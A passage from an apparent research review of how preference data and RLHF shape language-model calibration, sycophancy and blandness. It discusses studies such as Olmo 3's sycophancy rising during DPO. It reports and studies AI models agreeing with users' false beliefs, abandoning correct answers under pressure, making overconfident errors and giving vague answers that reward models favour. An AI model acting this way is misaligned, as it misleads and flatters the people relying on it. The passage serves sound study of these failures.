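Zhou and colleagues also found that base models used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while models trained with RLHF did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, the model with only supervised fine-tuning still followed the base model's pattern. This suggests that RLHF caused the shift, although the models may have differed in other ways.

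In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence scores to two copies of the same response, giving one a random score from 7 to 10 and the other a score from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the benchmark labelled the response as worse.

The paper's evidence that this bias makes language models more overconfident is mixed. It reports that reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model worsened calibration. Calibration error did rise slightly in most comparisons for Mistral 7B, but it fell in 9 of 12 for Llama 3 8B. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, Llama's error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points as its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident in every group of answers, these figures imply that its average stated confidence was already 98.5%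 after SFT and 99.6% after RLHF, so RLHF may have raised it a little.

Clear comparisons can help to reduce overconfidence, and one of the paper's remedies relies on them. Leng and colleagues selected pairs whose responses had very different scores, then trained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on the chosen response and low stated confidence on the rejected one. They didn't try the method on close pairs, which would probably suit it badly because the rejected response may be just as good and deserve just as much confidence. In a test on common-sense questions, Llama's calibration error was 22.2 points with the ordinary reward model and 12.1 with the corrected one, using the same training prompts.

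Newer reward models still penalise expressions of uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent. They measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, then repeated the test with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" added to the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points.

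It is reasonable to prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one. Wrong answers, however, should score better with a hedge, and usually they didn't. On a set of school maths questions, the four recent models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 6% of the time. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI was an exception on another benchmark, PlausibleQA, where it preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time.

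The penalty for hedging was easy to remove. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Subtracting it brought the average penalty close to zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Evidently, a reward model can judge quality without penalising doubt. The study didn't train any language models with these reward models, so it doesn't show how much of the penalty would carry over to them.

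### Where the mix could still matter

The evidence that reward models penalise doubt is stronger than the evidence that overstated labels cause overconfidence. Leng, Fein and their colleagues tested the first claim by keeping the answer fixed and changing only how confident it sounded. *Constitutional AI* changed only label strength, but didn't measure whether the trained model became overconfident. The before-and-after studies changed a whole stage of training. None of these studies trained models on different mixes of clear and close comparisons and then measured their calibration.

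The mix could still affect how clearly a preference against hedging shows up in the data. Suppose a hedge lowers a response's reward by 0.5. Against an equally good response, the hedged one's chance of winning falls from 50% to 38%. If it would have been 3 points better without the hedge, its chance falls only from 95% to 92%. Hedging therefore changes the outcome of close comparisons more often than lopsided ones. With enough data, though, a reward model should learn the same 0.5-point penalty from either kind of pair.

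A low β could turn a slight dislike of hedging into a strong habit. In the counts from Zhou and colleagues, about 47% of the texts with phrases of doubt were chosen and 53% were rejected. If the hedges alone caused that difference, the optimal model at a β of 0.1 would have about 0.31 times its original odds of hedging. A model that started out hedging half of its answers would end up hedging about 24%. Real training usually stops before that point. The effect can occur even if no label overstates how much judges dislike doubt.

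## Does the mix make models sycophantic?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) are the usual source for the claim that preference data rewards agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they found that a response matching the user's beliefs is more likely to win a comparison, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They also found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response. These findings concern which response wins, not by how much. Whether the mix of clear and close comparisons matters depends on whether agreement wins narrowly in many comparisons or decisively in a few.

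### When a slight preference becomes a reward for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference data pushes a model towards agreement. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide responses into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Let a be the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing responses that the starting model might write, and c the same average over its corrections. Ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by a/c.

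When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β. (The researchers' β is the inverse of the one used here.) Agreement then becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap of a pair is its log-odds, so the difference between the two average rewards equals the average log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing response and a correction, regardless of how many of those pairs agreement wins.

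Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up their cold. In nine pairs out of ten, the agreeing response mildly endorses the claim, and 60% of judges prefer it to a correction. In the tenth pair, the agreeing response urges the user to take a double dose of leftover pills, and only 1% of judges prefer it.

| Pairs in the data | Average win rate of agreement | Average log-odds of agreement |
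|---|---|---|
| All ten | 54.1% | −0.09 |
| Only the nine close pairs | 60% | +0.41 |
| Only the clear pair | 1% | −4.60 |

Agreement wins 54.1% of the judgements, but the average reward favours correction because agreement wins nine pairs narrowly and loses one heavily. If a developer drops that one clear pair, the average reward favours agreement. If a developer instead keeps only the majority label for each pair, agreement wins nine to one, and a reward model that treats all agreeing responses alike would learn log-odds of +2.20 for agreement. Even if trained on every individual judgement, such a model would still wrongly favour agreement, with log-odds of +0.16.

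Dropping close pairs would help in this example but would do harm if judges preferred flattery strongly and corrections only slightly. The example's pattern seems more likely when annotators follow guidelines like those of HelpSteer2-Preference, which call for a "much better" grade when only one answer is correct. When people pick the answer they would like to receive, the clear pairs could easily favour flattery.

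The result also depends heavily on weak optimisation. Suppose all the corrections have a reward of 0 and the starting model agrees half the time. Ideal training at a β of 20 lowers the share of agreement to 49.9%. With the same rewards, it raises the share to 57% at a β of 1 and to 98% at a β of 0.1. Training on the clear pair teaches the model not to recommend a double dose, but the model can still write mild responses that agree, which judges slightly prefer to a correction.

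Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the effect, as in their example where a few excellent corrections eventually outweigh agreement. They also suggest that amplification almost disappears if the starting model is confident enough to rarely agree. That holds when optimisation is weak, but in the antibiotics example with β at 0.1, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would end up agreeing 34% of the time.

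Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which weakens the guarantee further. If all the preference probabilities lie between 5% and 95% and the average log-odds are 0.41, the guarantee no longer holds once the reward model's predictions are off by an average of two percentage points. The researchers construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07.

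### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA to see how common the problem is. They added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it.

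The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. This is a high failure rate for questions with known answers, but the reward models still scored the correcting responses higher on most prompts.

The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the other prompts. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. The test isn't circular, however, because the responses used for sorting came from a different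 language model.

A version of the language model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. This fits the theory, but neither experiment examined the comparisons used to train the reward models. If a reward model scores agreement higher on a third of prompts, the cause could be thousands of slight preferences, a smaller number of strong ones, or an inability to distinguish true answers from false ones.

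Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 2, because someone who shares the user's mistake will regard the agreeing response as correct. They haven't tested this. If they're right, it would matter for any method that uses preference strength, since a mistaken judge could sincerely mark the agreeing response "significantly better", and a margin term or scaled loss would then reinforce the error.

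Their proposed remedy leaves the preference data alone and subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β ln(a/c), or about 0.39 in the antibiotics example with β at 0.1. The researchers prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test it on a real model. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, including implied agreement.

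### Olmo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO

Blank and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Every model in the study answered all of these questions correctly at first. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research in the field proves the answer wrong. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these exchanges in which the model switched to an incorrect answer.

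| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta learning pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

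The rate rose from about 12% to 32% during DPO and hardly changed afterwards. Most of the rise came from the delta learning pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. (The paper's main text gives 35% for these pairs alone, but its detailed results give 38.1%.) The judged pairs, for which GPT-4.1 selected responses from a pool of 23 models, had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

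The same contrast appeared with Tülu 3 8B on another set of prompts. DPO on its original preference data, which GPT-4o had judged, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new responses, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

Training on the difference between chosen and rejected responses matters. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that learn from both produced rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, so the effect isn't specific to DPO. The 44.5% figure is doubtful, though, because that model gave no readable answer in about half of its second turns.

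The 0.6% after reversing the labels is less encouraging than it looks. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model often ran out of space before naming an option. In a further test, the same model switched 81.7% of the time when the user objected by naming a specific wrong answer. Reversal seems to have taught the model to repeat itself only when the challenge is vague.

### No small group of pairs is responsible

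Blank and colleagues found no examples in the preference data of a model giving in to a user. Only 4% of the data consists of conversations with several turns, and only 11 of those involve a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both responses make the requested correction, and the chosen one is better written or more complete.

A language model also rated all 259,786 pairs for agreement with the user. About 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. In 3,761 pairs, exactly one response endorsed a false belief the user held, and that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. When the user's belief was true, the agreeing response was chosen 87.3% of the time.

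These are the pairs that matter in the theory from Shapira and colleagues, and here they heavily favour correction. Across all the labels, the log-odds for agreeing with a false belief are −2.13, so the data should have made the model less willing to endorse one. Yet Olmo 3 became more sycophantic. The two papers measure different situations, since in one the user states a false belief at the outset and in the other the user rejects a correct answer. Even so, a general reward for agreement can't easily explain the increase in Olmo 3's sycophancy.

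Filtering the data did little to reduce sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then removed up to 60,000 training pairs whose two responses differed in the same direction. The technique's developers had earlier eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by removing 30,000 pairs.

A second technique scored each delta learning pair by how well it fitted a model instructed to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the model at most three points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. The technique did work on Tülu 2.5, an older collection of preference data built without delta learning.

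The amount of data mattered much more than the choice of pairs. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 random delta learning pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, and 33.0% with 100,000. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. If so, a developer couldn't remove it by discarding the clearest or the closest comparisons, unless the filter removed most of the data.

### The size of the gap or the teachers' habits

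In Olmo 3's delta learning pairs, one model wrote every chosen response, and it is much more capable than the model that wrote the rejected ones. Sycophancy could therefore come from the capability gap or from the stronger model's habits. Blank and colleagues favour the second explanation. On their test, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, is over 20 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. They propose that the student model learns this difference even from responses unrelated to sycophancy.

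To test the idea, they trained 15 more students, using pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. For each pair, they divided the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen responses by that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. The logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. The pattern also roughly predicted the result for the judged pairs, after the researchers averaged over the many models that had written them.

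In most of these pairs, however, the larger teacher is also the more sycophantic one, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Based on the published rates for the 15 new students and the original delta learning student, the logarithm of the teachers' size ratio explains about 82% of the variation, slightly more than the teachers' sycophancy does. A few pairs of teachers help to distinguish the two explanations.

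| Chosen responses from (sycophancy) | Rejected responses from (sycophancy) | Student's sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |

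The student's sycophancy rate started at 12.5%. Training it to prefer Qwen3 14B's responses over Qwen3 4B's nearly doubled that rate, and training it on the reverse preference cut the rate by about half. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, so these results follow the teachers' capability rather than their habits. The OLMo 2 results lean toward the habits explanation, because the student became more sycophantic when it learned to prefer the smaller but more sycophantic teacher. The two Llama rows fit that explanation badly, because the teachers with nearly equal sycophancy rates produced a larger increase than the teachers whose rates differ by almost 19 points.

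The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the labels has the opposite effect without changing the gap. Perhaps a larger gap moves the student further, and the way the teachers differ determines the direction. The relevant difference may be something other than sycophancy. Qwen3 0.6B hardly ever changes its answer when the user only objects, but it does so 59.1% of the time when the user names a wrong answer, compared with 54.0% for Qwen3 32B. By that second measure, the small model is the more sycophantic teacher. It may seem firm under a vague objection only because it tends to repeat itself, and a student would learn to avoid repeating itself when the small model's responses are always the rejected ones.

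If the teachers' habits cause the sycophancy, developers can keep their clear comparisons and choose teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or use a judge and a large pool of models, as Blank and colleagues recommend. If capability gaps cause it, matching the teachers' sycophancy won't be enough. The experiments don't show what role the preference strength of individual pairs plays, because nobody graded the pairs for strength or trained separately on the clear and close ones.

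### Sycophancy before preference tuning

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference tuning is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after each stage of training, using three benchmarks:

- SycEval has the model answer questions in school maths and medicine, then measures how often pressure from a user turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
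- A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues opens with a user's biography and views, then measures how often the model takes the user's side. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures how far the model protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice, for example by validating the feelings of someone who has behaved badly.

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every case, the SFT model's score was already at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's. SFT generally raised scores on ELEPHANT more than any other stage did. Olmo 3's average rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during SFT and then to 87.9% during DPO.

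Expressing one score as a percentage of another understates some of the changes. Tülu 3's score on the opinion questions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during DPO. Measured from the neutral point of 50%, its bias towards the user grew by about a fifth. Some changes also partly cancel out in ELEPHANT's average. On posts from Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, DPO raised the rate at which Olmo 3 validated the user from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the rate at which it accepted the user's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%.

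Stages without preference pairs can have larger effects than DPO. Olmo 3's score on the opinion questions rose by 11.7 points during its final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, compared with 2.2 points during DPO. The base models were already easy to sway on SycEval, scoring between 59.0% and 78.4%. But base models often produce confused answers, so a changed answer may reflect instability more than deference.

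Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic answers to the opinion questions from other answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activates it. SFT and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so the researchers infer that SFT exposes a model to more sycophancy overall.

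This part of the case is weaker. In all three families, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones on average, so the preference data did favour the direction. DPO learns from that difference, which a count of examples doesn't capture. The direction also probably doesn't measure sycophancy alone. The highest-scoring datasets for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of school maths problems about characters such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson. Amplifying the direction in Olmo 3 raised its sycophancy on open-ended prompts by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

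### Two results for the same model

Both teams tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints, but one found that sycophancy more than doubled during DPO and the other found increases of two to four points. The first two rows below come from Blank and colleagues and the others from Yang and colleagues.

| Test of Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User objects without naming an answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
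| User objects and names a wrong answer | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval, all questions | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, school maths | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Opinion questions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the user says. In SycEval, the user always names a wrong answer, sometimes claiming to be an expert or citing an invented paper. Blank and colleagues left such challenges out of their main figure. When the user did name a wrong answer in their tests, the SFT model gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO could make it almost no worse. Both teams agree that, on this kind of challenge, Olmo 3 was already highly sycophantic before preference tuning and DPO changed little.

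Lack of room for an increase doesn't explain everything, because the SFT model gave way less than half the time on the maths questions in SycEval, and DPO still added only 6.6 points. The tests differ in other ways that could matter. In half of the SycEval exchanges, the wrong answer appears before the model has replied, so they don't test whether it will abandon an answer it has given. SycEval also starts from the questions each checkpoint answers correctly, so the questions change between stages, whereas Blank and colleagues used the same 1,000 easy questions throughout.

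Even the doubling is an average over 11 very different challenges. During DPO, the rate rose from 10.3% to 59.5% on one challenge and stayed at zero on another, so a different choice of challenges could have made the increase look much larger or smaller. The rate for vague objections matters because real users often say that something looks wrong without offering an alternative, but it doesn't measure sycophancy in general.

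The teams agree more than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues found four increases, three of which were for Olmo 3 during DPO, one on each benchmark they used. Both teams also found that Tülu 3's original DPO data made the model slightly more likely to keep its answer when challenged. The effect of preference tuning therefore seems to depend on the dataset, and an average over three models obscures this.

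SmolLM3 complicates the case against delta learning. Part of its preference data comes from the same two Qwen models as Olmo 3's delta learning pairs, yet preference tuning lowered its scores on SycEval and ELEPHANT and left its opinion score unchanged. However, SmolLM3's Qwen pairs were meant for its reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues switched off for SycEval, so the SycEval result may not reflect their effect.

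Preference data could still be partly responsible for sycophancy that appears after SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading models generated much of the SFT data, and that those models had themselves been preference-tuned. An SFT model could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. The researchers can't trace this influence because the developers of the leading models don't publish their training data.

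## Does the mix make models bland or evasive?

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat. A useful answer is no, because bacteria can produce a toxin that survives reheating. A model can hedge this answer in at least three ways. It can state uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but I would throw it away"). It can be vague and say that storage, temperature and handling all affect food safety. Or it can decline to take a side and say that some people eat such rice while others prefer not to.

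Blandness and evasiveness can have different causes, and training that reduces one may increase the other. Much of the research instead measures how conventional a model's text is or how similar its answers are to one another. For example, a model that tells the same coffee joke every time is bland but not evasive.

### How close pairs could teach blandness

When two responses are about equally good, something other than quality decides the label. Random choices roughly cancel out across a dataset, but if most judges share even a slight preference, the labels on thousands of close pairs will together favour it. NVIDIA's tie-break in favour of the shorter response creates such a preference deliberately. Without a tie-break rule, judges may favour text that is familiar, safe and unlikely to offend anyone.

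Some labels on close pairs are nearly random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of responses on a 10-point scale, and the scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively. Both models still picked a winner when asked to choose, but on many near-tied questions they picked a different one when asked again.

Other labels reflect real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 compare responses that it had earlier scored equally. GPT-5 picked the better one 66.3% of the time when the true gap in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. Noise and quality therefore affect the labels alongside any shared habit, and the habit matters only if it is consistent.

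### A preference for typical text

The best-documented habit of this sort is typicality bias, a preference for text that resembles what people usually write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, connect it to findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to believe text that is easy to process. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives a response, and write the reward as

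r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α ln π₀(y | x)

where u is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal RLHF model gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The second factor is the same for all equally good responses, so only typicality separates them. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely responses to likely ones. For example, if two equally good jokes start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, they end up at 69% and 31% when α equals β (γ = 2), and at 88% and 12% when β is a quarter of α (γ = 5).

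To measure the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer2 in which people rated each response for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response was usually rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with standard errors of about 0.07. Each standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47, which would raise an even chance to about 59%.

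That is a modest lean, but a low β magnifies it like any other preference. At a β of 0.1, ideal training raises the factor of 1.42 to the tenth power, which is about 33. (The measured α can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the researchers measured typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response.)

The responses in each pair were tied only on correctness, though. The more typical one may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case part of α measures quality. The same problem affects a second test, in which five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. People may have chosen the preferred responses because they were better.

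The bias also does not seem to be confined to ties. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was still 0.46 to 0.49. Typicality, like a dislike of hedging, decides close comparisons more often than clear ones, but removing the close comparisons would probably leave most of the bias in the data.

### From typical labels to bland models

The claim that biased labels lead to bland output is an inference. *Verbalized Sampling* measures the bias in human ratings and derives its effect on the trained model mathematically. Its main experiments test a remedy, which is to ask a model for several responses and their probabilities. For jokes, this raised a diversity score from 30.0 to 62.5. Asking only for five jokes raised it to 58.8, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the theory. Both results suggest that variety survives preference tuning but that the usual way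 of asking doesn't bring it out.

Separate evidence suggests that preference tuning narrows what models write. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. But it also cites research that points to a different cause. Researchers traced a stock story pattern, involving a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, which could explain the pattern without any habit on the judge's part. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that models can be too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

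Sameness is also hard to measure. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about time and found a river in 80.5% of the 750 responses. They don't dispute that this is concentrated, but they object to a similarity threshold that earlier researchers had used as a sign of convergence, because 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed it. Answers to the same prompt share vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ.

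If typicality decides between equally good responses, a developer can favour rarity instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, a method that keeps responses that are both good and rare.

### Vague answers that reward models like

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vagueness more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o write two versions of each answer, about equally long. One covered many aspects of the topic in general terms, while the other explained the most relevant aspect in depth. In their example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that exercise supports health and enhances well-being. The test itself used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a reader would want specifics.

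Four reward models preferred the vague version of an answer about 61% of the time. Their choices differed from the majority vote of three human experts on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than the experts did.

The researchers suggest that annotators penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. That would fit the tie-breaker explanation, since a judge who finds no error in either response might pick the one that seems to cover more. But the imbalances the researchers highlight in the reward models' training data concern lists and jargon. When only one of two responses used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

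List formatting may explain part of the result for vagueness. In the published example, the vague answer covers eight topics, each under a heading, while the specific one is ordinary prose, and reward models in the study preferred list-like formatting 89.5% of the time. The researchers also served as the experts themselves, and they knew what the test was for.

The experts had a clear preference in many of these pairs. The agreement rate implies that all three picked the same answer in about 57% of the pairs where a majority chose a winner, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. Reward models can evidently favour vague answers even when experts clearly don't.

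The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make the rejected responses in existing training pairs vaguer, then fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 of the resulting pairs. The models' preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points and their disagreement with the experts by about 23, with almost no change on RewardBench. Making a rejected response worse probably makes the comparison clearer, so clear pairs helped here because the two responses differed in vagueness. Clear pairs about arithmetic might not have reduced the bias.

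### When judges want different things

An even split can also mean that people want different answers. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, sorted disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Format played a part in 20% and 32% respectively, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and outright errors, including hallucinations, in 14% and 24%.

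A reward model that captured such disagreement would give the two responses in a pair closer scores when annotators disagreed than when they agreed. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance at using this score gap to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones, with AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label should help in theory, but it didn't with roughly 10,000 pairs per dataset. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did better, with AUROCs of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

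AI judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge chose a winner about as often when people disagreed about a pair (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). It also chose a winner in 42.6% of the pairs that most people had called a tie.

When judges are divided, training usually pushes the model towards the majority's preference instead of a compromise, because a low β magnifies that preference. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that starts out equally likely to write either ends up writing the short answer 98% of the time at a β of 0.1. It almost never satisfies the other 40%, even though their preference was reasonable.

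A compromise wins only if it is among the responses being compared and judges vote for it. Suppose a user asks about a contested policy, and the model is equally likely to argue for it, argue against it or give a neutral summary. In the table, two groups of 100 judges compare every pair of these answers.

| Judges | Outcome of the comparisons | Ideal model at a β of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 supporters and 50 opponents, with a fifth of each side preferring the summary to their own side's answer | The summary beats each side 60 to 40 | Neutral 97% of the time |
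| 60 supporters and 40 opponents, who all prefer their own side's answer and then the summary | The supporting answer beats both others 60 to 40 | Supports the policy 93% of the time |

No comparison in the table is more lopsided than 60 to 40, yet one group trains an evasive model and the other an opinionated one. The distribution of preference strengths alone therefore can't predict whether a model will be evasive. A model becomes evasive when the neutral answer is the second choice of nearly everyone who has a side and the first choice of a few people on each side.

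### Letting preference strength vary

*MixDPO* (the paper, not the method from Pang and colleagues) tries to accommodate different people by letting preference strength vary across comparisons. In its example, two responses discuss whether companies should use AI to screen job applicants, one stressing efficiency and the other fairness. Two annotators may both choose the fairness response, one with a strong preference and the other with a slight one.

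The method averages the predicted preference probability over its learned distribution of β. The loss is −ln E[σ(βh)], where h is again the change in the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one.

Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and the model heavily favours the rejected response, with h at −50. The loss is 2.0, compared with 5.0 for DPO at a β of 0.1. The label also affects the model about 85% less than under DPO, so a single label that contradicts a firm pattern matters much less.

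The researchers tried two families of distribution, log-normal and gamma, on three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators and was designed to capture differences in values. Community Alignment covers several cultures, although the researchers used only its English examples. HH-RLHF served as a more uniform control. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
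|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gains on PRISM were substantial for Pythia and small for Llama. The gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF, which is odd for a method that should behave like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform.

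On PRISM, Pythia also separated preferred responses from rejected ones more widely for annotators of every age group, gender and education level. This is encouraging, but a model that had only moved further from its starting point would also show wider separation.

MixDPO doesn't address opposed preferences, as the paper acknowledges. It models people as sharing one idea of quality and differing in how strongly they respond to it. If judges split 60 to 40 on the same comparison, DPO at a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by 58 in the ideal case, and the two-value example above multiplies them by about 65, so the mix doesn't help the minority. The experiments didn't measure hedging.

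### Fewer doubts and vaguer answers

Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, which probably makes language models state uncertainty less often. It doesn't necessarily make their answers more specific, because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt, as in "exercise supports health."

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model's best guess, 1847, has a 60% chance of being right. The model could answer "1847", "I think 1847" or "the mid-nineteenth century". A judge who checks facts gives 1 point for the right year and −2 for a wrong one, deducts half a point for "I think", and gives the vague answer 0. On average, "1847" scores −0.2, "I think 1847" scores −0.7 and the vague answer scores 0. The vague answer has the highest average score until the chance that 1847 is right passes two-thirds. If the judge never checks facts, "1847" always scores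 1 and beats the vague answer.

Judges who dislike expressions of doubt can still reward vague answers if they catch specific mistakes. If they miss those mistakes, their dislike of doubt should lead models to make confident errors.

Some of the AI judge's verdicts in *Diverging Preferences* fit this pattern, favouring stock advice and broad coverage over responses that admitted a limit. When people disagreed about which of two refusals was better, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22% and lost 71%. On ambiguous prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked for clarification.

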